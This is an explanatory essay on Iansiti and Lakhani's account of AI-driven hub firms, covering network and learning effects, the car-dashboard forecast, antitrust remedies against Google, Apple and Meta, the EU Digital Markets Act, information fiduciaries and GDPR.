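# Marco Iansiti on regulation and public policy for AI-powered firms

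## Hub firms and the 2017 warning about them

Marco Iansiti is a professor at Harvard Business School who studies how digital technology changes companies and the competition between them. He and his colleague Karim Lakhani warned in *Managing Our Hub Economy* (2017), a Harvard Business Review article, that a few digital companies were coming to stand between most other businesses and their customers. They feared that these companies, which employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, would capture so much of the economy's value that inequality would worsen and society would become less stable. Their book, *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), explains how such companies operate.

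Iansiti and Lakhani use "AI-driven firm" to mean a company in which software carries out the tasks that deliver value to the customer. People design the system, and computers then set the price on Amazon, recommend a product on Walmart's app, or decide whether a borrower qualifies for a loan from Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company that grew out of Alibaba. The AI can be fairly simple. Ranking the posts on a social network, for example, doesn't require a machine that reasons like a person. On page 4 of the book they use the term "weak AI" for a system that performs a task people used to do, and they argue that this is already enough to change how firms work.

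Their example of product suggestions shows which limits software can remove. A shop that wants to advise customers well has to hire and train salespeople, and someone good at selling fishing rods may be no good at selling baby clothes. Every new employee also adds coordination work. Amazon's recommendation software serves more customers without adding that work (scale), applies what it learns from a customer's books to videos and clothing (scope), and improves with each purchase (learning).

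### The basic concepts

A hub firm is a company that many other firms must go through to reach their customers, as retailers and manufacturers go through Amazon's marketplace. In 2017 Iansiti and Lakhani listed eight leading ones: Alibaba, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. A hub firm's power comes from a competitive bottleneck, a point of access to customers that it controls and other firms cannot avoid. Their first example is Google's Android phone software, which lets Google charge a fee on transactions with Android users and influence what information reaches them and what data comes back.

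A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The book's example is the fax machine. The first one was useless on its own, and every later buyer made the earlier machines more valuable. The effect can also run between different groups, as when Uber's riders benefit from more drivers and its drivers from more riders. People dispute how fast the value grows. Under Metcalfe's law, the total value of a network with *N* users grows as *N*², so doubling the users quadruples the value. Others prefer *N* log *N* or simply *N*. The choice matters a good deal, though Iansiti and Lakhani treat it as secondary. If the total grows only in proportion to *N*, each user gets the same value as before, and by their own definition there is no network effect.

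A learning effect exists when a product improves as it gathers more data from its use. Google's search engine is the standard example, since more searches let its algorithms spot common patterns sooner. Microsoft's Bing partnered with Yahoo to gain users but, according to the book, still could not compete in search advertising because Google had spent years experimenting on a much larger flow of data. Learning effects fade, however. Iansiti and Lakhani write that accuracy rises roughly with the square root of the amount of data and then levels off. They also reprint a chart from Baidu's research group on models trained on text, whose fitted curves imply that doubling the data cuts the prediction error by only about 4.5 percent.

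Multihoming means using several competing platforms at once, as when a driver works for both Uber and Lyft. It limits what a hub firm can charge, because a driver who dislikes one app's terms can take the next ride from the other.

### How markets tip toward hubs

Iansiti and Lakhani begin their warning with computing power, which doubles about every two years under Moore's law. As it grows, digital tools take over more of the work in any industry that uses computers, which is now nearly every industry. They then argue that because most devices are networked and sending one more copy of information costs almost nothing, network effects grow stronger and services become easy to combine. Ant Financial, for example, started with payments and data on Alibaba's shoppers, expanded into wider financial services and insurance, and had over half a billion users three years after it was founded.

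Iansiti and Lakhani then draw on the work of the physicist Albert-László Barabási. In the late 1990s, he and his colleagues studied the World Wide Web and observed that nodes with many connections attracted more of the new ones, so a small fraction of nodes became hubs. Iansiti and Lakhani expect the same to happen in commerce once transactions move onto digital networks. A company with many connections will attract more, and each new firm that connects to it will make it more important.

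All this changes how much a firm gains from being large. In a traditional business, the value a firm creates levels off as it adds customers. A carmaker needs a certain volume to produce efficiently, but beyond that point extra customers give it little advantage over a smaller rival, so several carmakers can coexist, each offering something different. On an advertising platform, more users attract more advertisers, and having more ads makes it easier to match each one to the right person. The largest platform therefore has the best product and draws still more users. Such markets tend to tip, meaning nearly all the business moves to one or two firms.

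Mobile phones are the main evidence. Before the iPhone, a dozen or so large manufacturers competed on hardware and made healthy profits. Then Apple's iOS and Google's Android connected phones to apps, and each new app made its platform more attractive. By 2017, Motorola, Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm had left the business. Google and Apple took most of the profit, while most app developers and other manufacturers got a modest share at best. Once a hub firm dominates one market, it can bring its users and data into another. Iansiti and Lakhani call this a "digital domino effect" and name health care, agriculture and industrial products among the markets likely to be next.

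The argument is weakest where it moves from the web to commerce. Barabási's observation is about the number of links, and a website with many links may have no way to charge anyone for them. A firm also needs customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, and whether it has them varies by market. Iansiti and Lakhani themselves qualified the argument three years later. A rider in Boston gains nothing from Uber's drivers in San Francisco, so a challenger can enter one city at a time, and such markets usually stay competitive. The book's account of Windows also complicates the argument. In the late 1990s, about six million developers wrote programs exclusively for Windows, and its position looked secure, but it weakened when software moved to the web and to phones. Windows lost much of its power to other hubs, though, which fits the 2017 claim that the hub economy would last, even if individual hubs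 do not.

### The car as a test case

Iansiti and Lakhani used the car industry to show how hub firms might come to dominate another industry. In the United States, it provided more than seven million jobs and nearly $1 trillion in yearly sales. Americans spent an average of almost an hour a day commuting. Self-driving cars would turn that hour into free time, and Iansiti and Lakhani thought that access to people during it could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States alone. They give no calculation, but if 100 million people each commuted for an hour on 250 working days a year, they would spend 25 billion hours commuting, and $200 billion would work out to eight dollars an hour.

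Apple and Google were best placed to win this prize. Many carmakers had already adopted their CarPlay and Android Auto systems, which put a phone's apps on the car's built-in screen. Both companies also had maps, as well as advertising networks that could target ads to a passenger's location. Iansiti and Lakhani imagined a "Drive there" button that appears with the ad and sends the car to the shop. In such a world, buyers would care most about software that the carmaker does not control. The vehicle would become a commodity, and good brands could no longer charge as large a premium.

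They saw two ways for carmakers to resist. One was OpenCar, a dashboard system from the supplier Inrix that left the manufacturer in full control. Apple's and Google's systems limited how far a carmaker could customize the display and required access to the car's own data. But OpenCar had no advertising or commerce business to pay for it.

The other was Here Technologies, a mapping company with roots in Navteq, an early digital map maker. Nokia had bought Navteq, and in 2015 Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, normally fierce rivals, jointly bought the mapping business from Nokia for €2.8 billion. Here offered outside developers tools to build location-based ads and services. Iansiti and Lakhani thought the carmakers were assembling a shared platform to keep Google and Apple from turning maps into a competitive bottleneck. They said such an alliance works only if its members share a strong commitment.

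### Advice to firms that depend on hubs

Most companies will never become hubs, but Iansiti and Lakhani encourage those with enough foresight and money to try, as General Electric was doing with its platform for industrial machines. Their first recommendation for the rest is to sell through several hubs. Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, connected its system to as many music services as it could, including Apple's, Amazon's and Google's. A firm can also give its business to a weaker platform to help it survive. Deutsche Telekom did this when it chose Microsoft, rather than the larger Amazon Web Services, as its cloud partner in Central Europe.

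Finally, firms can pool their resources. IBM and Hewlett-Packard backed the open-source operating system Linux against Windows, and volunteers around Mozilla built the Firefox browser, which ended Microsoft's control over access to the web. By 2017 people were pooling data as well as code. OpenStreetMap volunteers mapped the world, and Mozilla's Common Voice collected recordings so that others besides Google and Amazon would have enough speech to train on. Iansiti and Lakhani thought such joint action might be the best competitive remedy for hub power.

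Selling through several hubs, or multihoming, helps most where customers use several hubs too. Iansiti and Lakhani note that many smartphone app developers write for both iOS and Android, while the vast majority of consumers stay with one or the other for years. They conclude that Apple and Google find it hard to make money from developers and earn their profits from consumers. But a developer with an app in both stores can still reach iPhone owners only through Apple, and the 2017 article itself reports that Apple and Google earn billions from third-party apps. Hub firms also discourage multihoming. Uber arranged car leases that drivers could keep only by completing enough Uber rides, and Amazon charged sellers more to ship orders that came from other websites.

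Pooling has a better record, but shared code that frees firms from one hub can also help build the next. Linux became a lasting alternative to Windows, and Android, the first bottleneck in the 2017 article, runs on the Linux kernel.

Iansiti and Lakhani give government a secondary role. They answer "We believe not" to the question of whether the trends can be reversed. They place the main responsibility on the leaders of the hub firms, who they think should share value with the businesses around them, and they expect regulators to step in where those leaders fail. They mention data portability, users' ability to take their data to a rival, as an idea others have suggested. They also disclose that both of them work or have worked with some of the companies they discuss.

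### The car forecast in 2026

Nine years later, carmakers are still competing with Apple and Google for control of the dashboard. General Motors had left CarPlay and Android Auto out of its electric cars and floated dropping them from all its models. Then Ismail (2026), in *GM Finally Gave Up the Fight Against CarPlay and Android Auto*, reported in September that GM had announced a new system that includes both, starting with trucks. Apple's and Google's content will appear in a large window beside GM's own apps, apparently without taking over the whole screen. But GM's electric models still won't support CarPlay, according to AppleInsider's *GM confirms CarPlay still isn't coming back to its EVs* (2026). Whitcombe (2026), in *Car manufacturers are ditching CarPlay in 2026*, also found that some manufacturers no longer want drivers to use phone systems in their cars. Carmakers clearly share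 the 2017 worry about who controls the screen, and GM's partial reversal suggests that defying customers' habits hurts a carmaker.

Here has survived, mostly as a supplier. It says more than 220 million cars have been sold with its map on board, and HERE Technologies (2025) announced that it would provide the maps for BMW's next generation of in-car computers. Its owners also buy from its competitors. BMW was the launch partner for a detailed lane display from Mapbox, according to Telematics Wire's *Mapbox introduces 3D lanes for smarter, more realistic navigation* (2026). In January 2025 Google Cloud's *Mercedes-Benz and Google Partner on AI-powered Conversational Search within Navigation Systems* announced that Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, would use Google's AI agent and map data, first in its new CLA model. Mercedes-Benz keeps its own assistant and display, and Google supplies the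 information about 250 million places behind them. Iansiti and Lakhani recommended this kind of multihoming, but one member of the alliance they described as a counterweight to Google now relies on Google for part of its navigation.

So far, commuters have gained their free hour mainly through robotaxis. Alphabet owns the leading operator, Waymo, which Ismail reports plans to enter Tokyo by 2027 in partnership with a Japanese taxi app and a taxi company. A hub firm is therefore among the leaders, as expected, though Waymo got there by running the taxi service rather than by selling ads on other companies' dashboards.

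The clearest loosening of the bottleneck came in April 2025, when the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), obtained commitments from Google to end restrictions on how carmakers use its services. Google had offered carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant only as a bundle, and its contracts restricted the use of its maps together with those of other providers. Under the terms in the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google*, Google will license each service separately and allow its map content to appear on rival maps such as OpenStreetMap. Carmakers may still prefer the bundle. According to CarSifu's *Google lifts restrictions on digital car products* (2025), it was not yet clear when the authority announced the deal whether they would mix components from different suppliers.

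## Break-ups, fines and switching between platforms

The Bundeskartellamt's agreement with Google is a conduct remedy, which changes how a company behaves. The main alternative is a break-up, which splits a company or forces it to sell a business. Iansiti and Lakhani reject break-ups in their 2020 book and prefer to regulate conduct, though they say little about which rules they want.

They accept that concentration is a problem. On page 194 they describe the antitrust complaint that Spotify, the Swedish music service, filed against Apple in March 2019. Like any other app developer, Spotify can reach iPhone owners only on Apple's terms. Apple took 30 percent of purchases inside iPhone apps, and Spotify argued that this fee made it impossible to compete with Apple's own music service. Apple answered that its strict control kept quality high and malware out.

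Their other example is Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells on it. Shop owners had complained that Amazon moved into the most attractive product lines and became their rival. The researchers Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied more than 150,000 products in 22 subcategories and found substantial evidence for the complaint. They also found that Amazon's entry lowered shipping costs, which benefited shoppers.

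On page 196, Iansiti and Lakhani dismiss break-ups in a single sentence, arguing that if a court splits a winner-take-all business, one of the pieces will win the market again and recreate the problem. They instead want "an effective and responsive regulatory framework", which they note Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also called for. On pages 222 and 223, they discuss the European competition authority's fines against Google over its search service and Android. They grant that the authority may have achieved many of its goals, but doubt that fines are the best remedy for such deep-rooted problems. They call the choice of remedy a crucial open issue.

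### Would one of the pieces win again?

To illustrate the argument with an invented example, suppose a network has 100 users, and each user's benefit equals the number of users they can reach. A court splits it into one firm with 60 users and another with 40, and neither firm's users can reach the other's. Switching firms is enough trouble that users do it only if their benefit rises by more than 10. Someone at the smaller firm gets a benefit of 40 and could get about 60 by moving, so they move. Each departure makes the smaller firm less attractive to those who remain, so they leave too, until only one firm is left.

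Now suppose the court also makes the two firms interoperable, so that users of one can reach users of the other. Everyone then gets a benefit of 100 at either firm, and moving costs 10, so nobody has a reason to move.

| Illustration | Users at each firm | Benefit per user | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Just after the split | 60 and 40 | 60 or 40 | 5,200 |
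| After the smaller firm empties | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10,000, less 400 in switching costs |
| Split, with interoperability | 60 and 40 | 100 | 10,000 |

Interoperability also limits prices. Without it, the larger firm could charge about 30 more than its rival before users left, because they would lose contacts worth 20 and face switching costs of 10. Interoperability would let users keep those contacts, so the firm could charge only 10 more.

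But the result depends on the numbers. If the court had split the users 52 to 48, a user who moved would gain about 4 and lose 10, and both firms would survive. They might also survive if each user dealt mainly with a small group and the split kept the groups together, or if people could easily use both networks at once. Iansiti and Lakhani use these last two conditions, network clustering and multihoming, to explain why ride-hailing stays competitive. Their argument against break-ups therefore holds for fewer companies than the eight hub firms they listed in 2017. They limit it to "winner-take-all" businesses but don't say which hub firms those are.

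### Separating different businesses

The main objection is that many proposed break-ups would not split a network in two. In October 2020 the Democratic staff of the US House antitrust subcommittee published *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*, a report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. They recommended that Congress consider separating dominant platforms from other businesses that depend on them. Amazon, for example, might have to choose between running its marketplace and selling its own products there. Buyers and sellers would all stay on one marketplace, so there would be no smaller half for them to leave.

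Such a separation targets the conflicts in the book's two examples. A company that runs a marketplace but sells no products of its own has no reason to copy its sellers, and one that runs an app store but no music service has no reason to handicap Spotify. Undoing a merger is also different from splitting a single network. Instagram and WhatsApp had their own users before Facebook bought them, and many people use both. Iansiti and Lakhani address neither kind of break-up in their one-sentence argument.

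The best reply is that separation would leave the competitive bottleneck in place. An independent App Store would still be the main way to reach iPhone owners and could still charge Spotify 30 percent, so somebody would still have to regulate its terms. The economist Jean Tirole adds in *Competition and the Industrial Challenge for the Digital Age* (2023) that separation is harder in practice for digital businesses. When governments separated networks from services in industries such as telephones and electricity, they could identify a bottleneck that would stay the same for many years. Digital technology changes faster, so the bottleneck may move before a court finishes separating two businesses.

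This reply is stronger than the one in the book, because it applies even when the separated businesses never compete for the same users. But separation would still help, because a regulator has less to police when the marketplace owner has no products of its own to favor. The House staff wanted rules as well as separation, including bans on discrimination and duties to interoperate. So the disagreement is mostly about whether separation adds enough to such rules to be worthwhile, and Iansiti and Lakhani offer no evidence on that.

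### What fines have achieved

Spotify's complaint later became a good test of their doubts about fines. In March 2024, five years after Spotify complained, the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple another €500 million for similar restrictions on app developers, under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. The second fine was roughly half a day of Apple's worldwide sales. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), officials were still assessing Apple's revised terms a year later, and Apple's appeal was pending.

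A fine takes money from a company without directly giving developers like Spotify the different terms they need, but it can help them get those terms. The Commission also fined Meta, Facebook's parent, in April 2025, because its users had to either let it combine their personal data or pay for a subscription. By the end of January 2026, Meta was offering a free version that uses less personal data. While under investigation, Apple improved the screen where iPhone users choose a browser, and the Commission closed that case without a fine. Fines seem to work best as a threat that makes a company negotiate over its conduct. This is compatible with what Iansiti and Lakhani wrote, though they did not make the point.

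### Moving data and connecting platforms

The 2017 article compares data portability, which others had proposed, to keeping a phone number when changing carriers. The comparison leaves out that keeping a number is useful because phone companies connect calls to each other's customers. Someone who takes their photos from Facebook to a new social network still can't reach the friends who stayed behind.

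In the example above, portability might lower the cost of switching from 10 to 2. The smaller firm's users would then leave more readily, and even a 52 to 48 split would end with one firm holding the whole market. Portability without interoperability can therefore speed up concentration where network effects are strong. Portability does more good where a hub's advantage comes from its data on each customer. A new shopping service that can read a customer's Amazon history can make useful recommendations on the first day.

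The Digital Markets Act requires both. It applies to seven companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", a term close to "hub firms". Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) were on the 2017 list. The other two are Booking and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Gatekeepers must let users move their data for free and in real time, and let them authorize another company to collect it. Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft must also give outside developers access to features of their operating systems. Meta must let rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger, first for messages between two people, then for group chats, and by September 2027 for voice and video calls.

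The duties took effect in March 2024. In April 2026 the European Commission concluded in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) that the law had made markets fairer and did not need amending. The Commission was reviewing its own work, and its staff's figures are more modest than its conclusion. The staff count about 40 outside companies that have connected to the portability tools and "thousands" of people who have used them to download their data, in a union of about 450 million. A tool for moving messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones could matter more. A test version came out in December 2025.

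Connected messaging services are the closest real counterpart to the interoperable firms in the example. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025 with connections to WhatsApp. BirdyChat includes messaging in a set of office tools, and Haiket transcribes voice messages as people speak. Other providers had expressed interest, but none had connected by the time of the review. One likely reason is that messaging apps are free and people can easily keep several on a phone, so an established rival gains less from connecting than the example suggests.

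The Commission also considered requiring social networks to connect with one another, but decided it was too early. An outside study had found that this would be technically harder than connecting messaging services and that demand was limited. Europe therefore has yet to try the obvious alternative to break-ups in social networking, where break-ups are most likely to fail for the reason Iansiti and Lakhani give.

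Access to operating systems has brought mixed results. Apple received more than 100 requests from developers and released solutions for 22 of them. One solution lets other companies' apps work as alarm clocks without keeping the phone's screen on all night. Alphabet received more than 50 requests and had released no solutions. But Android was more open in some ways before the law took effect, since its users could install apps from outside Google's store.

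The clearest change came from a simpler rule, under which Apple and Alphabet must now show users a screen with a choice of browsers and search engines. Commission staff cite browser makers' own reports that Aloha's new users rose by 250 percent and that the number of people using Firefox daily on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These increases are from a small base, and they don't show how much business Apple's Safari or Google's Chrome lost. But they suggest that many people had been using the default browser because it was there. For those users, a visible choice may be more useful than the right to take their data with them.

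### The Google search case

American courts have had to choose between break-ups and conduct remedies more directly. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had unlawfully monopolized general search. The government argued that Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers denied rivals the scale they needed to improve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Iansiti and Lakhani use the same learning effect to explain why Bing could not catch up.

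On September 2, 2025, Mehta ordered several remedies. According to the Department of Justice, they include a ban on exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and a duty to share data and offer search services to rivals. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, qualified competitors get a single release of data from Google's index, such as which pages it has visited and when. They also get some data on how people click on results, with privacy safeguards and a limit on how often Google must provide it. A single release will go out of date as the web changes, so it will help rivals get started but won't give them a permanent share of Google's new data.

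Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He also rejected mandatory choice screens, according to the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes. He let Google keep paying to be the default as long as the deals are not exclusive. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Alphabet's shares rose more than 6 percent after the ruling.

The outcome fits Iansiti and Lakhani's position well because the company stays whole and the remedy targets its conduct and its data advantage. But Mehta's reasoning was different. He wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. He did not need to predict that one piece of a divided Google would win again, and selling Chrome would not have divided the search engine anyway. The rise of generative AI as a possible rival also played a key part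 in his decision, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). This consideration is closer to Tirole's worry about a bottleneck that moves.

A year later, Judge Leonie Brinkema made a similar choice in a separate case about Google's advertising technology. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, its exchange for online ads, and DFP, the software publishers use to manage their ad space. Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Brinkema considered a break-up too complex and thought interoperability and data sharing would achieve the same result. DFP must now work with rival exchanges the way it works with AdX, for six years rather than the fifteen the government had requested.

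Montoya objects that Google repeatedly invented new tactics when it gave up old ones, and violated remedies that authorities in other countries ordered. This is the hardest problem for anyone who prefers conduct remedies, which work only if a monitor can keep up with a company that knows its own systems far better. Iansiti and Lakhani themselves say that regulators don't fully understand the systems they try to change. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found Google guilty and then left it with its "competitive weapons". He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

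US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. The third failure is weak evidence of how judges view break-ups, however, because the judge never had to decide whether Meta should sell Instagram and WhatsApp. He ruled in November 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly.

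Both sides have appealed the search ruling. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, went further and argued for a sale of Chrome. It told the court that an independent owner would open a distribution channel that Google now controls (MediaPost, *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues*, 2026).

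Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, which would remove the basis for every remedy. It argues that it competed on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in the trial court over what the existing order requires. Google says that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

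## Data rules, self-governance and the design of regulators

In chapters 8 and 10 of *Competing in the Age of AI*, Iansiti and Lakhani discuss personal data, the harm digital companies can do, and who should write the rules for these companies and check that they obey them. They give most of this work to the companies' own leaders and call for a new kind of regulator to support them.

### Five kinds of harm

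On page 178 they sort the harms into amplification, bias, security, control and inequality. All five come from the scale, scope and learning that make these companies successful.

Software optimized for clicks amplifies a false claim when it finds the people most receptive to the claim and keeps showing it to them. Iansiti and Lakhani cite a study of 2.6 million Facebook users, which found that people who read anti-vaccine posts ignored information contradicting those posts. Platforms can also amplify prejudice. Airbnb hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names, though nobody had organized the discrimination.

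Bias can also come from an algorithm's training data. Amazon found that its software for screening job applicants marked women down because it had learned mostly from men's résumés. Labels from experts can have the same problem. In research at Iansiti and Lakhani's Harvard laboratory, dentists and facial surgeons reading X-rays missed about half of the dental disease, so software trained on their labels will learn to miss it too.

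Their main security example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which lost the personal data of 147.9 million people in 2017. A US government center had identified the software flaw two days before the attackers found it on an Equifax website, and the attackers then went unnoticed for 76 days. Under inequality, they discuss complaints by Spotify and by Amazon's sellers about the terms hub firms set. Control is a platform's ability to stop outsiders from misusing what it lets them connect to, and Facebook's failure to stop such misuse led to the best-known scandal in the book.

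### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University, had an old Facebook app that ran under the company's pre-2014 rules, which let an app collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. Kogan used money from SCL Group, the parent of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, to pay people to take a survey and download the app. About 270,000 did. He obtained data on more than 50 million people through them, or roughly 185 for each person who had consented. Cambridge Analytica turned the data into psychological profiles of some 30 million people, which political campaigns could use to target voters.

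The *Guardian* reported on the scheme in December 2015. Facebook replied that its terms allowed researchers to use such data only for academic purposes and prohibited its sale. It told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica said, apparently falsely, that it had. Facebook also had the right under its agreement to demand an audit but did not insist on one at the time. The full scale of the scheme became public in March 2018, when the *New York Times* and the London *Observer* published a joint investigation.

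On page 191, Iansiti and Lakhani say only that skipping the audit "might have been a mistake", and suggest that Facebook may have held back because thorough audits are so difficult. This is generous to Facebook, which took the word of a company it had just accused of breaking its rules. An audit would have cost Facebook money and might have produced embarrassing news, while the people at risk could not complain because they didn't know anyone had their data.

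Iansiti and Lakhani conclude that the more open a platform is, the greater the risk. This complicates the case for data portability and interoperability, which also require a hub firm to give outsiders access. Users can move their own purchase history to a new shop without exposing anyone else, but a list of friends or a conversation includes data about other people, so a rule that makes it portable has to specify whose permission is required.

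### Keystone strategy and sharing value

Iansiti and Lakhani's main answer to such harms is the keystone strategy, which Iansiti had developed with Roy Levien in *The Keystone Advantage* (2004). In biology, many other species depend on a keystone species, so removing it damages the whole ecosystem. A hub firm has a similar position among the businesses around it. It follows a keystone strategy when it keeps those businesses healthy because its own success depends on them. Iansiti and Lakhani count Google's work on removing bias from its algorithms and Facebook's removal of harmful videos as examples (p. 197).

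In 2017, Iansiti and Lakhani had applied the idea to money, asking hub firms to build "value sharing" into their business models, which they said the firms had both "rational and ethical reasons" to do. Amazon earns something on every sale its merchants make, so it loses if they fail. Iansiti and Lakhani gave Microsoft and Uber as cautionary examples. Microsoft neglected the developers and companies around its PC software and lost out to Linux in cloud services. Uber had to improve its treatment of drivers after they complained and competitors offered them better pay.

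The strategy depends on partners having alternatives. Uber's drivers could work for Lyft, but Spotify cannot reach iPhone owners without Apple, so Apple has less to fear from treating Spotify badly. A hub firm's self-interest therefore protects its partners least where they face a competitive bottleneck, which is the situation that worried Iansiti and Lakhani.

Sharing value can also cost a hub firm money even when it helps everyone else. Suppose developers sell $100 worth of apps through a store that takes 30 percent. The store cuts its fee to 20 percent, and sales rise to $120. The developers now keep $96 instead of $70, but the store collects $24 instead of $30. Sales would have to reach $150 for the store to collect $30 again. The cut is good for the network as a whole, but a store run only for profit won't make it unless it expects much more growth later.

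Harmful content raises the same problem. Iansiti and Lakhani explain that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do damage by giving people what they respond to. Balkin, a law professor at Yale, goes further in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), arguing that selling access to users gives social media companies "perverse incentives" to surveil, addict and manipulate them. Iansiti and Lakhani reply (p. 228) that Facebook cannot stay successful if it keeps frustrating and alienating its members. That may be true of harms that members notice and resent, but someone who enjoys anti-vaccine videos is not frustrated, and the child who catches measles as a result may not use the platform.

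Company law gives directors little support for putting the wider economy ahead of their company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a stockholder argued that directors should avoid activities that benefit their company but harm the economy as a whole, because investors who own shares in many companies bear that harm too. Laster, the judge, ruled that directors owe their duties to the stockholders of the company they serve. Directors can still spend money on safety if they believe it will help the company in the long run. A keystone strategy is therefore allowed, but it gives directors no reason to prevent harm that is profitable and likely to remain so.

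### Information fiduciaries

A legal duty could apply in those cases. Iansiti and Lakhani relate their keystone idea to the information fiduciary, a proposal they take from Balkin and Zittrain's *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016). A fiduciary must by law act in another person's interest. Doctors and lawyers, for example, must keep their clients' secrets and may not use them against the client. Balkin and Zittrain want similar duties for companies such as Google and Facebook. Google Maps should not call a route the best one because a pancake restaurant along the way paid $20. Facebook should not use its data to remind only one party's supporters that it is election day.

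Balkin and Zittrain propose a bargain to get companies to agree. Under a 1998 copyright law, a website that promptly removes infringing material after a complaint is safe from copyright liability. Congress could make a similar offer on privacy. A company that accepted would promise to keep data secure, disclose breaches, avoid using data to abuse its users' trust, and pass data only to others who accept similar rules. In return, federal law would override a wide range of state and local privacy laws. A company that declined would stay under the state laws. Balkin and Zittrain expected the cost of obeying many different laws, and the threat of class-action suits, to make the offer attractive.

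Fiduciary duties and keystone strategy are less alike than Iansiti and Lakhani suggest. Zittrain (2018) explains in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* that fiduciaries must put the other person's interests above their own when the two conflict. A keystone strategy is based on the assumption that they don't conflict. Fiduciary duties and keystone strategy also protect different groups. An information fiduciary owes duties to the people whose data it holds, so those duties wouldn't protect Spotify or a merchant on Amazon.

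The best-known criticism is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users as long as only advertisers pay. They also reject the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs to know a patient's secrets to treat the patient, they point out, but a social network can connect friends without tracking them across the internet. Patients also understand roughly what a doctor does, while surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know it classifies their interests and traits.

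Their larger, political worry is that the proposal will encourage "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' market power. In an interview with Fitch, Pozen called the bargain "a raw deal for the public", because state attorneys general have done much to enforce privacy rules and California has passed a sweeping privacy law. He also thought Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should worry anyone who wants to keep a break-up of Facebook possible. Iansiti and Lakhani, who reject break-ups, quote the bargain on page 198 without discussing what the public would give up.

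Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, replied that the duties are fully consistent with those that managers owe to shareholders and would transform existing business models. He agreed that the duties cannot replace antitrust law. He also asked for more than he had in 2016. American law shields platforms from much of the liability for what their users post, and Balkin would make them earn that protection by accepting fiduciary duties, opening themselves to other applications that accept the same duties, and letting regulators inspect their algorithms.

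Balkin is more convincing on the law. Directors who keep a factory within its pollution limits are not betraying their shareholders, even if breaking the limits would be cheaper. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* adds that financial companies have long worked under similar arrangements without courts or regulators identifying the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe. But Khan and Pozen's economic point still holds. A company that depends on targeted advertising will read a broad duty of loyalty as narrowly as it can, so the duty's effect depends heavily on who enforces it. Pozen prefers clear bans on particular ways of making money, which leave less to interpret.

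The duties might have helped in the Cambridge Analytica case. Balkin wants them to "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data is legally bound as well. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica would then have owed a duty directly to the 50 million people. Under Facebook's terms, Kogan and the firm answered mainly to Facebook, which at first accepted Cambridge Analytica's word that the data had been deleted.

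### Europe's data protection law

The European Union instead imposed binding rules through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people rights to see and erase the data a company holds on them. On page 222, Iansiti and Lakhani praise it for protecting everyone by default, including people who never change their settings. They also report a "significant worry" that large technology companies will find it easiest to comply, so the law will raise costs for start-ups and strengthen the firms that already dominate.

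The worry is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million legal review would cost a company with $10 million in sales 10% of its revenue, but a company with $100 billion in sales only 0.001%.

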